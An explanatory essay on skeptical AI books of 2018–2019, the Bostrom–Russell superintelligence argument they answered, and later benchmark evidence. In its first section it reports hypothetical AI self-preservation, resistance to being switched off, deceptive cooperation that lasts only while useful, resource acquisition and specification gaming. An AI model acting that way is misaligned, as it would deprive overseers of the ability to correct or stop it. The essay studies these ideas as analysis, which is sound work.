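# Skeptical popular AI books of 2018–2019 and the fear of superintelligence

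## The five books and the argument they answered

Between February 2018 and November 2019, six writers published five popular books in which they argued that the public should not worry much about superintelligence, a machine intellect much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The books are Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's *Rebooting AI* (2019), Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and Janelle Shane's *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019). Pinker thought the fear was confused. Marcus, Davis, Mitchell and Shane mostly thought it was premature, because the artificial intelligence (AI) of the day often failed at simple things. Lee thought it was a distraction from the jobs that automation would destroy.

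The fear of superintelligence owed much of its public standing to *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that a superintelligence would be very hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. Bill Gates recommended the book, and Elon Musk made headlines by agreeing that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The policy researcher Miles Brundage noted in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that, despite the attention, mischaracterizations of Bostrom's ideas were common.

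The other main statement of the case is *Human Compatible*, by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Viking published it on October 8, 2019, after the books by Pinker, Lee, and Marcus and Davis had come out. Mitchell's and Shane's followed within a month. The skeptics could therefore answer Bostrom and Russell's earlier talks and articles, but hardly Russell's book. *Human Compatible* does respond to one of the skeptics, arguing against Pinker by name.

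### The argument step by step

Reduced to its bones, the argument runs:

1. Machines may come to exceed human ability in nearly every field.
2. Ability does not fix goals, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal.
3. A wrong goal, pursued by a very capable machine, could be disastrous.
4. Such a machine may be hard to correct once it is running.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, counted general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which a superintelligence would have to exceed human ability. By that standard, the chess computer Deep Blue did not qualify, and neither did a corporation, which can do things no individual can but does worse than a single person at many others. People usually expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come first, meaning AI that can handle about the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Superintelligence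 might follow soon after, because a machine that is good at research could do research on AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. This is called recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version is nicknamed "foom". Bostrom thought in 2003 that the last stage might take days rather than years.

The argument does not depend on that speed. Russell makes the case without it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article drawn from his book, where he asks only what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. The argument does not depend on an early date either. In the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by mid-century, and stressed that it could come much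 sooner or much later. Russell's own guess, according to the reviewer Steven Poole, was around 80 years. The two camps disagreed less about timing than the tone of the dispute suggests.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out at length the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He can therefore grant a philosopher who might object that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them, because a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty moral insight requires. He allows small exceptions, since a very simple system has no room for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. Russell illustrates the thesis with a self-driving car,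 which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

The thesis concerns what is possible and leaves open which goals engineers will manage to instill. On that separate question, Bostrom thought it would be technically easier to build a machine that cared only about calculating the digits of pi than one with human-like values.

**The wrong goal.** Russell finds the danger in ordinary engineering practice. Engineers build or train a system to achieve an objective, which can be a goal, score or reward. Russell calls it the standard model of AI to build machines that optimize a fixed objective supplied by people. People cannot write down everything they care about, and whatever they leave out of the objective does not count in the machine's plans. The result is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it.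 Small cases already existed in 2019. Russell points to social-media algorithms that were built to get clicks and learned to do so by manipulating users' preferences. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not intend. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, endorsed Russell's book and described the worry as machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend".

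A thought experiment about paperclips made this argument famous. In 2003, Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team that mistakenly builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine has no malice toward anyone. It converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal because that would lead to fewer paperclips. In the 2014 interview, Bostrom added that the machine would have a reason to eliminate people, who might switch it off, and a use for the atoms in their bodies. Giving it a modest target would not obviously help. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, he imagines a machine with the goal of making just 32 paperclips. After making them, it can always use more resources to check that there really are 32, and it will keep checking if doing so uses up nothing it cares about.

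The story is easy to mock, and Pinker did. But Chen (2014) reported in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom meant it to expose a habit of thought, not to make a forecast. People picture a superintelligence as a particularly clever math nerd, and so assume it has human motives.

Bostrom explains why a paperclip factory would consume everything else through instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give a capable planner the same subgoals. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology, and acquiring resources. Nobody has to program these in. A machine that calculates digits of pi will calculate more of them if it still exists next year and has more computers. Bostrom lists several conditions that affect this tendency. For example, expansion may not be worthwhile for a machine that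 faces rivals of similar power or has no easy way to get resources.

According to Russell, AI researchers most often responded that people could always just switch a superintelligent machine off. He replies that the machine will have foreseen this and taken precautions because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off, even if it has no fear of death. He compares switching it off to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, by putting stones on the right squares. Bostrom asks how much better the other great apes would do against humans if every human had an off-switch at the back of the neck.

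Bostrom's 2012 paper also raises a less obvious problem. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi may cooperate with people because cooperation currently serves that goal, and it will look much like a machine that shares their aims. It will stop cooperating once it expects to compute more digits by destroying humanity. Its good behavior today is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave later. This part of the argument depends heavily on the assumption that the machine plans well ahead and understands its own situation. If it doesn't, people can deal with the problem by unplugging it.

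If all four steps hold, superintelligence poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The steps imply only that such a catastrophe could happen, and give no date or probability. Bostrom's 2003 paper nonetheless ends by recommending that people build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it might protect them from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology. Russell wanted to replace the standard model with machines that start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from how people behave. This would give the machines a reason to accept correction.

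### AI in 2018 and 2019

Most of what impressed people at the time came from deep learning, which means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. For example, a network that sorts photographs by whether they contain an animal starts with random values for its adjustable numbers. A training program gives it a photograph that a person has already labeled, measures how far the network's guess is from the label, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the guesses become good, including on new photographs that resemble the old ones. Nobody writes the rule the network ends up using to recognize animals, and it can't easily be read off from the numbers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* retells Mitchell's story of a graduate student who trained such a network. It turned out to be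 classifying pictures with blurry backgrounds as animal pictures, because nature photographs tend to have them.

Other systems learned from a score instead of labels, a method called reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, combined it with training on human games and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The method works with any reward signal, and Russell thinks this is why engineers take the orthogonality thesis for granted.

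In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an adaptation from his book, Pinker listed the decade's advances, including driving cars, captioning photographs, recognizing speech and beating people at *Jeopardy!*, Go and Atari games. Voice assistants on phones and kitchen speakers, such as Siri and Alexa, could set a timer or play a song but soon failed at anything like a conversation. Synthetic speech had become rather good. According to Asia Society's *Dr. Kai Fu Lee*, Lee opened a talk in September 2018 with an audio clip of President Trump speaking what sounded like perfect Mandarin.

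Each of these systems did its own job and little else. They were also brittle, meaning that they performed well on familiar cases but failed when the situation changed slightly. Pinker mentioned a captioning program that described an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac, and a game-playing program that could not handle the slightest change in the scoring rules. Marcus and Davis traced such failures to a lack of common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, time, space, causes and people that humans use without noticing. They favored hybrid AI, also called neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or models of the world.

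Language was the area of AI about to change fastest. Large language models, the deep-learning systems that now underlie ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text. In 2018 few people outside the field had heard of them. OpenAI announced GPT-2, the first to attract wide notice, in February 2019. It could write several fluent paragraphs, but the text then tended to wander off the subject or contradict itself. Marcus and Davis had finalized the text of their book in January 2019, a month before GPT-2 and more than three years before ChatGPT.

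Self-driving cars probably did the most to make people distrust AI forecasts. In April 2019 Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the following year, but they did not arrive. Pinker had observed in 2018 that people were still not ready to let self-driving cars loose on city streets. People who had seen such predictions fail had some reason to discount talk of superintelligence too, though a missed product deadline is weak evidence of what machines can eventually do.

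### What the books were, and how much they had to say about superintelligence

| Book | Author and profession | Published | Intended reader | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enlightenment Now* | Pinker, psychologist at Harvard | Viking, February 13, 2018 | General readers gloomy about the state of the world | Reason and science have made life better, and AI takeover is a myth |
| *AI Superpowers* | Lee, investor and former head of Google China | Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, September 25, 2018 | Readers interested in business and world politics | China has caught up with the US in AI, and lost jobs are the real crisis |
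| *Rebooting AI* | Marcus and Davis, cognitive scientist and entrepreneur; computer scientist at New York University | Pantheon, September 10, 2019 | Lay readers, with an eye on the AI field | Learning from statistics is too narrow, and trustworthy AI needs common sense |
| *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* | Mitchell, computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute | Farrar, Straus and Giroux, October 2019 | Nonspecialists who want to know how the systems work | AI does well on narrow tasks without understanding them |
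| *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* | Shane, research scientist and author of the blog AI Weirdness | Voracious, November 5, 2019 | Anyone curious, no background needed | AI goes wrong because it is too limited, not because it is too clever |

Only Pinker makes superintelligence a main target. In his chapter "Existential Threats," he reviews a range of feared catastrophes, granting that climate change and nuclear war are serious but treating AI takeover with open scorn. He directly attacks the argument's steps about goals and control, and retells the paperclip story to reject it. Even so, this is part of one chapter in *Enlightenment Now*, a book about human progress that Publishers Weekly lists at 576 pages.

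The others spend a few pages on the subject. Lee discusses it in a chapter called "Utopia, Dystopia, and the Real AI Crisis" before moving on to employment. AI and Faith's review *AI Superpowers* quotes him as putting AGI "many decades, if not centuries" away, and in IEEE Spectrum's interview *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he called the AI of the time "just a really smart pattern recognizer". Superintelligence does not appear in Marcus and Davis's chapter titles or in any of Mitchell's sixteen, though Mitchell does call her prologue "Terrified", after the feelings of Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who supervised her doctorate. Santa Fe Institute's *New book* (2019) describes her larger aim as warning readers not to trust automated systems more than they deserve. According to one bookseller's description, Shane's *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* offers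 plenty of reassurance that Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, is not about to take over.

Writers who gave the argument only a few pages could still know it well. Davis (2014) wrote a critique of Bostrom, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, within months of *Superintelligence* coming out. He mainly disputed the idea that giving a machine ethical behavior would be especially difficult. Five years later he and Marcus were still optimistic on that point. McLaughlin (2019), in a short review of *Rebooting AI*, reports their view that a machine that understood time, space and causality could follow a general instruction such as not to injure a human being. Mitchell answered Russell in a *New York Times* opinion piece on October 31, 2019, about three weeks after *Human Compatible* appeared. Pinker and Russell argued the matter directly in a recorded debate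 in June 2020.

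## The claim that AI does not understand and that human-level AI is far off

Mitchell begins her book with Douglas Hofstadter's fear of AI. In 2014 she accompanied him to a meeting on AI at Google's headquarters in California, where, according to The Christian Science Monitor, he spoke of his profound fear that the company's ambitions would turn human beings into "relics". Kassan, in *Ten Years Away*, mentions two programs that had upset Hofstadter, one that had beaten the world chess champion and another that had composed a piece people could not tell from real Chopin.

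Hofstadter apparently feared that a machine might equal the qualities people most prize in themselves, and do it by fairly shallow means. He does not seem to have shared Bostrom and Russell's worry about a machine with the wrong objective. Mitchell answers him near the end of the book, in a passage quoted in The Wire Science's *A Guided Tour of AI and the Murky Ethical Issues It Raises*. She did not think that a "bag of tricks" would match those qualities, and she saw no superintelligent machines on the horizon.

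Mitchell argues that AI systems succeed by picking up statistical associations in their data, and that those associations often fail outside it. In her view, people cope with unfamiliar situations because they have concepts, notice that one situation is like another, and have a mental model of how objects and other people behave. Nobody knows how to give a machine these abilities, an obstacle she calls the "barrier of meaning", so she concludes that human-level AI must be a long way off.

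The argument ties a claim about how the machines work inside to a forecast of when they will perform as well as people. In 2019 there was little reason to separate the two, since machines lacked both understanding and human-level performance. But a machine could in principle do a job well by working quite differently from a person, and then the first claim would be true and the forecast wrong.

### Shortcuts

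Mitchell's simplest case is the network that sorted animal photographs by their blurry backgrounds. A machine, in her words, "learns what it observes in the data", and the blur was a good guide to the label. Testing the network on more photographs of the same kind would not have revealed that it relied on the blur, because the blur would have been there too.

Mitchell describes a photograph that a network correctly classified as a school bus. After researchers changed some of its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, the network classified it as an ostrich. Researchers also produced pictures that look like television static to people but that a network classifies as a particular kind of object with 99% confidence. Mitchell asks what exactly such networks have learned. It cannot be much like a person's idea of a bus, because people do not mistake buses for ostriches. An odd mistake alone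 does not prove a lack of understanding, though, since people suffer from optical illusions too.

The game-playing programs also failed to transfer what they learned. AlphaGo improved by playing about five million games against itself, but that practice was useless for any other game or task. This is why Mitchell remarked, in a line Kassan quotes, that "the lowest kindergartner in the school chess club is smarter than AlphaGo". A person who has learned a game can usually play a slightly different one, but in a similar example from Pinker, a program could not cope with a small change in the scoring rules.

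These examples are good evidence about the systems of the 2010s but weaker evidence about later ones, because each system in them had learned one task from one kind of data. Blur, for example, stops being a useful shortcut for detecting animals once the training photographs include many blurry pictures without animals. It was unclear whether much broader training would remove such shortcuts or only make them harder to find.

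### The Winograd schemas

Mitchell's strongest evidence seemed to come from language. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, in which a small change alters what a pronoun refers to. In Mitchell's example, "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full", "it" is the cup. If the last word is "empty", "it" is the bottle. Grammar isn't enough to tell which is meant, but anyone who knows what happens when you pour water can tell. These sentences are called Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, a pioneer of language processing, and some researchers wanted them to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. When Mitchell wrote, the best program scored 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

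In 2019, the year her book came out, RoBERTa, a language model with some extra training, did about as well as people on the Winograd schema test. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that it scored 90.1% on the original examples, up from 57.1% in 2018 for the first system to do better than chance. Marcus and Davis, with three co-authors, wrote a history of the test, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which reports that a number of systems built on large language models had passed 90% by 2019.

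One response, made in the 2023 paper, is that the test had weaknesses a system could exploit without anything like human intelligence. That may well be right, but it doesn't justify the forecast. If the schemas did require understanding, then machines had acquired some. If they didn't, then experts had chosen the task because they wrongly thought it needed understanding, and they might be wrong about other tasks too.

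In a passage that Kassan quotes, Mitchell called it "extremely unlikely" that machines could ever translate, or answer questions about a text, as well as people do if they learned only from online material and had "essentially no real understanding" of what they read. Large language models now do both about as well as capable people. Mitchell could reply that developers also train these models on human ratings and by trial and error, so they do not learn from online text alone. She could also grant that the models have some real understanding, but that would mean machines have begun to overcome the barrier to understanding. She made a similar prediction about speech recognition, adding that she had "been wrong before".

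### Concepts and analogies

Mitchell's own research was on analogy, and the last part of the book draws on it. If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? Most people answer pqrt, because they see the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The answer pqrd also follows a rule ("replace the last letter with d"), but to most people it seems to miss the point. Bongard problems are similar but use pictures. The solver has to find what distinguishes six drawings on the left from six on the right. For instance, every drawing on the left might show one large shape and one small one, while every drawing on the right shows two small ones. Each problem requires finding a new idea from only twelve pictures, so a huge collection of examples helps less than it would in sorting photographs.

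Mitchell thought that ordinary understanding consists largely of this sort of thing, together with knowledge so basic that people rarely state it, such as that a dropped object falls, or that a dog can move by itself and a stroller can't. One of her examples is a photograph of President Obama secretly adding a few pounds to the scale while a colleague weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer has to know how scales work and see that the colleague hasn't noticed. She suspected that machines might need bodies, and experience of the physical world, to learn such things.

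Her group at the Santa Fe Institute has kept testing machines for this ability, mostly with puzzles derived from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. In each pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. For years AI systems did poorly on these puzzles. The best entry in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of the hidden puzzles, and soon afterwards an early version of OpenAI's o3 model solved 76% to 88% of a different hidden set, depending on how much computation it used.

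*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether o3 was using the ideas the puzzles were meant to test. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The models received the grids as arrays of numbers standing for colors, and had to state the rule as well as produce the answer. On the answers alone, o3 scored up to 77% and people 73%. But when the researchers read the rules, they found that about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that worked for an unintended reason, compared with about 7% for people.

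In one puzzle, the solver has to return the color in the middle of a row. A human participant wrote that rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the values that occurred least often, sorted them by their code numbers and returned the second smallest, which happened to be right. Sonnet 4 is far more capable than the system that relied on the blurry background, but it too relied on a coincidental pattern.

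The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people saw pictures and nobody has checked what shortcuts they would find in arrays of numbers. About 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers were also too unclear to classify. When the models were given pictures, their scores understated their ability at abstraction instead of overstating it. With programming tools to help it read the image, o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%, so it often found the rule but failed to apply it.

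In September 2026, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, set a harder examination. They reasoned that someone who has really grasped a rule can do more with it than produce one answer. So for each of 400 ARC puzzles a model had to

- write a program that carries out the rule,
- tell examples that follow the rule from examples that break it,
- make up a new example,
- repair a spoiled one, and
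- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84–89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, and two Chinese models solved 63% and 73%. The models passed all five tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles, and on 1–8% of 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand.

Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a solver with an independent 90% chance on each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. The team also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort and did not measure how often people would pass all five. The most telling result does not depend on any of this. When a model wrote a correct program for a rule but failed another test of the same rule, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. A person who knew the rule and applied it would not contradict it so often.

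In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator for such puzzles and used it to make 1,600 new ones. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download, which trail the best models. The top scorer, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the answers right. It solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. It was good at finding centers and poor at counting, ordering and comparing.

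Mondorf and colleagues then examined the numbers inside the model after it had read the examples but before it began to answer. If the model represents what puzzles have in common, its numbers for two puzzles that involve recoloring something should be closer to each other than to its numbers for a puzzle that involves moving something. In the model's middle layers, this held for 73% of such comparisons, against 50% by chance. The figure hardly fell when the team compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the model forms something like a general notion of recoloring or moving, and surface resemblance does not explain it. The team has not yet shown that the model uses these notions when it answers.

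The same researchers trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. It fully solved 2% of them when given three examples of each rule and 58% when given 24, a higher share than any of the large models had managed from three. This fits Mitchell's account well, because the network needed many examples to find a rule that a person could be expected to see in a few. It also shows that a developer can get around the problem by supplying more examples.

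Mitchell was partly right about the inner workings of AI models, and more so than you would guess from their scores. Systems of 2025 and 2026 still take shortcuts and fail to apply rules they can state correctly. But the strong version of her view, that the models contain only surface statistics, looks wrong.

### "Really, really far away"

Near the end of her book, Mitchell asks how far off general human-level AI is. According to The Wire Science, she quotes the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, "We are really, really far away", and adds, "That's my view too." *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, her October 2019 reply to Russell, gives a more exact estimate of "many decades, if not centuries", the same words Lee had used in 2018.

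In that article she bases the forecast on the complexity of human intelligence, which she describes as a strongly integrated system whose emotions, desires and sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. She also infers that a generally intelligent machine would acquire values along with its intelligence. If all intelligence were this integrated, one would expect machines to gain their abilities late and more or less together. They have instead gained them piecemeal, which shows that much of what looked inseparable can be separated. For example, a model can now solve research problems in mathematics and still be worse than people at some judgments that take no special training.

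The book's main message was that people tend to overestimate advances in AI, which was true for most of the field's history. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they could not. Recently, most forecasters have underestimated progress instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

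Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that its AI had found to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also guessed that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, and it had reached 94% by September. Mitchell was one of many who expected too little. Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none.

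The best-known measure of the trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task, usually in software, takes a human expert, then fits a curve to a model's chance of success, which is high for short tasks and falls as they get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the time horizon on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that public models were still improving fast at the skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

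The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Estimates for individual models are also rough. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The previous record, set by a model released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. In January, Cotra had guessed that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too low.

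A time horizon measures what a model gets done but not how, so a defender of Mitchell can accept the whole trend and still deny that the models understand anything. The better defense of her forecast is that the tasks make the models look more capable than they are. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and much of programming, and progress has been fastest there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on tasks that need judgment. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

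Evidence from work inside companies suggests the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff hand to AI. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and perhaps the models do worse at it because they lack the kind of understanding Mitchell had in mind.

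The forecast that human-level AI is many decades away has lost most of its support, though seven years is too short a time to refute it and no machine yet does everything a person can. It rested on the idea that machines would stay stuck on tasks like the Winograd schemas until somebody worked out how to give them understanding, and they did not. Anyone who still holds it has to expect machines to lack judgment for decades more, even though they have needed only a few years to catch up with people at much of what researchers know how to score.

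## The claim that deep learning lacks common sense and must be combined with other methods

Mitchell thought that nobody knew how to give a machine common sense. Marcus and Davis agreed that nobody had managed it, but they made a detailed proposal in *Rebooting AI*. They argued that deep learning would not lead to human-level AI, and that researchers should combine it with an older kind of AI, in which people explicitly write down knowledge and rules of reasoning. Companies instead spent most of the next seven years giving deep learning more data and computing power, which tested their claim about deep learning unusually thoroughly.

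### What a reader has to supply

The book's main example is a passage from Laura Ingalls Wilder's children's story *Farmer Boy*, quoted in the chapter *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?* (Marcus and Davis, 2019). Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet full of money in the street and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with $1,500 in it. He snatches the wallet, counts the money twice and says with relief that the boy didn't steal any.

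Why did Thompson slap his pocket? Wilder doesn't explain, so the reader has to work it out:

1. People often carry their wallets in their pockets, so Thompson assumed that his was there.
2. People can drop things without realizing it, so he could go on assuming this after the wallet was gone.
3. Almanzo's question gave him a reason to doubt it.
4. Wallets hold money, money matters to people, and people hurry to check when something important to them may not be true.
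5. You can feel from the outside whether there is a wallet in a pocket, so a slap is a quick way to check.
6. Thompson felt no wallet and concluded that he had lost it.

Almanzo's next question, "Is this it?", requires the reader to make a finer distinction. "This" is the wallet in his hand, "it" is the wallet Thompson lost, and he is asking whether they are the same. A small change to the story would also change what a reader infers. Thompson would not have jumped if Almanzo had found his own grandmother's wallet, and Thompson would already have known his wallet was gone if a mugger had taken it at knifepoint.

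In November 2018, Marcus and Davis tried the story on the leading model then available on the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence's website. The model correctly answered how much money was in the wallet and who owned it. But when they asked what was in the wallet, it answered "counted the money", and it named Thompson as the person who found the wallet. They wrote that computers were "still functionally illiterate" and that deep learning was "not going to solve this problem".

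They were wrong about that, as one of their own examples shows. They discuss the sentence "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer". To work out who "she" is, the reader has to know that people don't answer their own calls. They wrote that deep learning "can't even begin to tackle this sort of problem". The sentence is a Winograd schema, and RoBERTa did about as well as people on the Winograd schemas the year the book came out.

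### Why more data was not supposed to be enough

Marcus and Davis had three main complaints about deep learning: it needs huge amounts of data, it is brittle, and it is opaque, so engineers have trouble finding out why it went wrong. Like Mitchell, they traced much of this to the network's reliance on correlations in its data.

Marcus and Davis found an example in Talk to Books, a Google tool from 2018 that encoded the sentences of 100,000 books as sets of numbers and returned the twenty sentences whose numbers were closest to those of the user's question. They asked it who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, and six of the twenty answers identified Judas. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", only two did. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", Judas no longer appeared in the answers.

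Marcus had a more technical argument, which he first made in 1998 and set out again in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020). Suppose you train a simple neural network to copy binary numbers, so that its output always equals its input, or f(x) = x. The training examples are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. The network learns to copy these and new numbers that also end in 0, such as 0110. Given 1111, a person answers 1111, but the network typically answers 1110.

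This happens because the network has a separate output for each digit. All the training numbers were even, so the last digit was always 0 and the last output learned to give 0. The other outputs learned to copy their digits, but that did not affect the last one. Marcus found that adding layers or making them larger did not help.

The rule "Whatever x is, return x" uses a variable, so it works for every number, including numbers that nobody has tried. Marcus calls this way of working symbol manipulation. It uses variables, particular values that a variable can take, and operations that treat all those values alike. Ordinary software works this way, and Marcus thinks people do too. He cites a 1999 experiment in which he and his colleagues showed that seven-month-old babies could pick up the pattern in "la ta ta" and recognize it in entirely different syllables.

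The copying example shows a real weakness, but in a small network of one particular design, trained without any odd numbers. The argument is much weaker if the training data cover nearly everything people write about, because few questions would then be very different from anything in the data. So it mattered a great deal whether adding more data would be enough to reach that coverage.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten attempts to build in human knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton had taken his examples from closed-ended tasks such as games, object classification and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. For example, nobody could have practiced for the problem the Apollo 13 engineers faced when they had to improvise an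 air filter for a damaged spacecraft before the astronauts ran out of air.

That was a reasonable reply in early 2020. But answering questions on any topic a user raises is also an open-ended task, and it is one of the things that more data and computation have improved most, so Sutton's rule held in the area where Marcus expected it to fail.

### The remedy

In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis listed four requirements for giving machines common sense. A program should start with some knowledge of time, space and causality, and probably of physical objects and people. It should be able to reason explicitly about how concepts are related. It should use one body of general knowledge for every task, rather than learn each task in isolation. And it should add to that knowledge gradually by observing and interacting with the world.

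Many researchers disliked the first requirement because they wanted machines to learn as much as possible for themselves. Marcus argued that a learner who starts with more has fewer possibilities to search through. He pointed out that deep learning already relied on one built-in assumption, convolution, which roughly means that a shape is the same wherever it appears in a picture. Yann LeCun showed in 1989 that a network learned to read handwritten digits more accurately with this assumption than without it. In a debate with Marcus in December 2019, Yoshua Bengio accepted convolution because it takes only "three lines of code", but he was wary of building in much more. Marcus answered that evolution had built a great deal into the brain, and that AI researchers should ask which starting knowledge helps most.

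Davis, Marcus and a colleague, Noah Frazier-Logue, had already written out a small part of such knowledge in 2017. They dealt with containers. Their axioms, simplified here, include the following:

- Two separate objects cannot overlap in space.
- A given quantity of liquid takes up a fixed volume, in whatever shape.
- A closed container completely surrounds an inner cavity.

None of the axioms is about kettles, but a program given enough axioms like these should be able to work out that water in a kettle with its lid on can only come out of the spout, even if the kettle has an odd shape and the spout is half hidden. When Marcus gave GPT-2 the start of that sentence, one of its continuations had the water coming out of "the top half of the kettle".

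Somebody would have to write an enormous number of axioms, since Marcus knew of no system that could learn them. Marcus and Davis admitted in the book that classical AI had been "mediocre at best at learning" and that language was too complex for people to encode by hand, which is why they wanted a hybrid. For example, a classical program might use a template to recognize "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth" but fail on "The moon lies roughly 240,000 miles away from the earth".

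One of their examples shows how a hybrid could work. Someone asked Siri for the nearest fast-food restaurant that was not McDonald's, and Siri returned three McDonald's. Correlations don't help much here, because people rarely describe a Wendy's as "not McDonald's". A hybrid system would divide up the job:

1. A neural network reads the request, however the user words it, and turns it into a structured form: fast food, nearby, exclude McDonald's.
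2. An ordinary program looks up the fast-food restaurants in the neighborhood. This gives list A, which might contain a Burger King, a Wendy's and two McDonald's.
3. The program makes list B, which contains every McDonald's.
4. It removes from A whatever is also in B. A − B leaves the Burger King and the Wendy's.
5. The neural network puts the result into a sentence.

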